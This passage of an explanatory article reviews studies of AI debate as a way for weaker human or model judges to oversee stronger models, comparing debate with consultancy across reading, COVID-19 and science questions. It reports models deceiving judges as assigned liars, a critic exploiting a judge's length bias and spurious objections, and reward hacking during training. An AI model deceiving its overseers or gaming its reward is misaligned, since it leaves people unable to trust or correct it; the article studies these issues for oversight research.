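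One possible reason was that neither writer had responded to the other. The same group therefore added a round of counter-arguments by ten new writers in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them five minutes for each judgment. The judges, who could decline to answer, were right 74.8% of the time with the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. When the experimenters penalized wrong answers more heavily, judges declined more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

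The third study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), did find a benefit. Its 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, served as debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time in 154 debates and 74% of the time in 96 consultancies, where the adviser was assigned the right answer half the time.

| | One turn | Two turns | Open-ended debate |
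|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Replies between debaters | None | One each | Every round after the first |
| Judge can ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison | Story and extracts | Story and extracts | Consultancy |
| Correct in the comparison | 72.3–74.0% | 74.8% | 74% |
| **Correct with debate** | **67.7–71.7%** | **72.2%** | **84%** |

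The last row doesn't show that longer debates add 12 points, because the studies made different comparisons. In the earlier studies, judges could search the story themselves and did fairly well without arguments. The 2023 study compared debate with consultancy, in which the adviser might be lying, and its judges knew almost nothing at the start. Later researchers have disputed whether consultancy is a fair baseline. The 2023 study also had no condition in which judges saw only quotations, so it can't show how much of the 84% came from the arguments.

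Quotations played a role similar to that of the truthful pixel. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the website checked against the story and highlighted. Anything else could be false. The extracts in the earlier studies were also genuine, but a judge with the whole story needed them less. The 2023 debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, though that is still a much larger share than one pixel of a photograph.

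The judge also had much more control than in the earlier studies. After each round, the judge could ask a question, tell the debaters which answer looked more likely, or end the debate. Each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies took 4.0. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write their statements, so the website hid this clue by showing both statements only when both debaters were ready.

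An opponent made it harder to hide evidence. Dishonest consultants, who faced no opponent, fooled the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 33% the judge had stopped after one round or right after a change of mind. Michael and colleagues think practice would reduce these errors, though it would also make debaters better at lying.

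The 10-point advantage is only modest evidence. If debate had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and this calculation assumes the sessions were independent, although many shared the same stories and people. The experimenters also introduced consultancy partway through the study, so the two groups had different mixes of participants. The 84% result is below the 90% OpenAI had wanted, and the questions test access to a text more than the ability to reason about unfamiliar concepts.

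The same study also replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with judges right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

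## Do human judges do better when AI models do the debating?

In the New York University study, judges who heard two copies of GPT-4 debate did no better than judges who heard one copy argue alone. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a clear benefit from debate with a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same collection of hidden stories, and software again checked the debaters' quotations against the text.

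They also made the debaters more persuasive by having the model write 16 versions of its argument for each turn and having another model pick the one a judge would probably find most convincing. A debate lasted three rounds and had a limit of 900 words. Consultancies had the same limit, so a consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater.

The researchers recruited and trained 30 people and kept 21 as judges. They selected people who agreed with the other judges and gave good explanations. They didn't check who had been right, because people who supervise a stronger AI may have no answer key. With only the question and two possible answers, people were right 60% of the time. This rose to 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their debate verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

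Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to accuracy. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an honest debater who had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Better debaters might therefore raise accuracy further.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 debaters, which they built from four language models by selecting for persuasiveness to different degrees. Every debater did better when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a persuasive debater argued against each other.

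With consultants, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the models' original training made them good at defending true answers and bad at defending false ones, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their arguments for false answers. In a debate, the honest side improves too. The 2026 image rerun found a similar difference between debate and consultancy.

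The tournament's judges were language models, so its results are only indirect evidence about human judges. The debaters had been trained in ways that encourage honesty, and a model that was trying to deceive might lie better. Khan and colleagues also say their results depend on the verified quotations. Without those quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the false answer is true.

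### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have no prior opinion about a story they haven't read, but people often have strong opinions about public questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore used 121 claims about COVID-19, including one about whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of it.

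The judges first said whether a claim was true. They then went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. They could ask questions during the rounds, and afterward they judged the claim again. The models had relevant source documents and cited them. Each format had 448 sessions, and sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's lead afterwards |
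|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges, but not among sceptics, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 20% of the time. (A figure caption in the paper marks the sceptics' result as significant, but the main text does not.) Sceptics still gained 7 points from debate, about as much as mainstream judges did. The lead was smaller among sceptics because they also gained from consultancy, while mainstream judges lost 7.5 points from it. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates.

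### No hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies by number of participants, dropped the hidden text. It included five experiments with 507 people in total. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model than the earlier human studies used. The judges weren't experts in the topics, which were scientific and technological developments such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. They had to answer without looking anything up.

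Each question offered one true and one false statement. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights weren't viable. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers. The liar replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judge had no verified quotation or guaranteed pixel to settle this, so they had to decide which account sounded more likely.

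In the main debate experiment, 92 people judged one debate each, and their accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% (38 correct answers) to 57.6% (53). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy among 80 people fell from 51.3% (41 correct answers) to 48.8% (39), but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing and didn't end far above it. If all 92 people had guessed, a result at least as far from 50% as theirs would occur about 18% of the time. The low start came from people who were wrong about the general topic, such as those who thought nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Only 20% of them began with the right answer to the specific question. Debate raised this to 44%, so most were still wrong.

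The same paper has better evidence. In two other experiments, people answered a question, read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Combined with the main group, they make 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is smaller than the headline figure of 16, but it starts close to 50% and is much too large to be due to chance.

The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues emphasize that accuracy improved significantly with debate and not with consultancy, but this doesn't show that the two methods differ significantly from each other. The direct test they report for human judges compares two versions of debate. At the end, 53 out of 92 judges were correct with debate and 39 out of 80 with consultancy. By a simple calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. For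 the change in each group's accuracy, the figure is about 3%, which favours debate more strongly, but it isn't corrected for the number of comparisons and partly reflects the debate group's low starting accuracy. With all 324 debate judges included, the figure is about 10% on either measure. The consultancy group was probably too small to settle the question.

Weighted voting was the most accurate method the researchers tried with human judges. They took people who had read the same debate, sorted them afterward into 72 groups of three, and gave more weight to the more confident votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, compared with 62.5% for a plain majority vote. The group members never met, and their votes came from the debate experiments already described, so this isn't separate confirmation that debate works. When small groups did discuss a debate, their accuracy barely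 changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), although they became more confident.

| | Khan and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Subject | A story hidden from the judge | COVID-19 claims | Science and technology |
| Evidence offered | Quotations checked by software | Cited sources | Unchecked claims |
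| Accuracy before or without debate | 60% | 63.2% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy with debate | 88% | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 78% | 60.0% | 48.8% |

Debate helped most when the judge couldn't read a text but could trust quotations from it. That fits the logic of the single-pixel game, but the studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. For example, Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, while Carro and colleagues' judges saw one debate each. Carro and colleagues also wrote their own true and false statements and didn't have experts check them.

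In the same study, replacing the human judges with AI gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. These models could already answer most of the questions, so debate could add little. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true argument came first and 27.3% when it came second.

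### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

In all three human studies, the experimenters told the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A judge who always believes such a consultant will be right 50% of the time. But people who ask an AI system a question normally get the system's own answer, and if the system is accurate, believing it may work well. Debate could therefore beat consultancy and still be worse than asking the AI directly.

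In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant defended the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it defended a falsehood. The overall figure of 60% is roughly the average of 84% and 37%, so it depends on how often the experimenters made the consultant lie. If judges had reacted in the same way to a consultant that defended the truth 70% of the time, they would have been about as accurate as they were with debate (70.1%).

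Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) use the same fifty-fifty rule in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and acknowledge that it probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They defend it as a model of the worst case, in which the people giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The rule also gives the judge the same starting odds as a debate between a true and a false answer, where nothing indicates in advance which side is right.

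The rule also gives researchers plenty of wrong advice to study. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confirmation Bias* that researchers can't use it to test one of the main dangers, which is that people stop checking an AI properly when they know it is usually right.

Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges, also tested open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. The judges were just as easily convinced when the adviser chose wrongly as when it chose correctly, so training on their verdicts would risk reinforcing the adviser's mistakes. In the matching form of debate, one debater chose its answer and an opponent argued for the other one. Judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first debater chose correctly, but much better when it chose wrongly.

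The more accurate method overall therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If a model rarely errs, a good opponent could persuade judges to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. Debate might still be the better way to train that model, because training needs to correct its mistakes.

The same study compared debate with having the judge answer alone, across nine sets of questions. Debate helped when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other questions, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, it helped a little or not at all, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters.

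*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also removed the forced lying. Its consultant never had to defend an assigned answer, and consultancy differed from debate only in having no critic. Its judges were language models too. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in that study only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

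There is less evidence from human judges. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. All of them could chat with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, and half also saw its arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly less. Those who also saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone.

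So people would have done at least as well by copying the model's answers. Seeing both arguments may have helped them a little, but this was a weak form of debate, with one argument per side and no replies. None of the three human studies of full debates included an adviser that chose its own answer.

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 people much more time and let them check GPT-4's answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong.

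### What happens when models train on debate

OpenAI proposed debate as a way to train models, but the human studies so far tested it as a way to get answers from models that had already finished training. A debater that practises many thousands of times with the same judge can discover weaknesses in the judge that never show up in three rounds with an untrained debater.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about the hidden stories. The judge became more accurate, but the judge was a language model and the debaters had to defend assigned answers.

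Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original proposal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without doing the task well. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed fixed during training.

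In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and its reward was the fraction of the judge's eight votes that accepted it, so six favourable votes earned 0.75. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued that it was wrong. The critic earned the remainder, or 0.25 in this example. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

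Without a critic, the model became steadily better at getting its solutions accepted, while its real accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked later and slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed close to that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

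This comparison also avoids the objection to consultancy, because the model without a critic always chose its own answer. It is the best evidence so far that an opponent helps judges even when the adviser is free to tell the truth.

But the debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early runs, the critic could write criticisms of any length. They grew longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors fully. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

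Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment from 2026 in which Wells and colleagues saw this happen. Wells and colleagues also trained models on mathematics with a weaker language model as judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that a key difference between the two experiments is that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems at the start. A critic facing a correct solution is like the liar in the cat-or-dog game, because it can win only by persuading the judge of something false.

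None of these training experiments had a human judge. People might see through spurious objections that fool a small language model, or they might have weaknesses of their own that a trained debater would find. We can't tell which from the human studies, because none of them used debaters trained against human judges.
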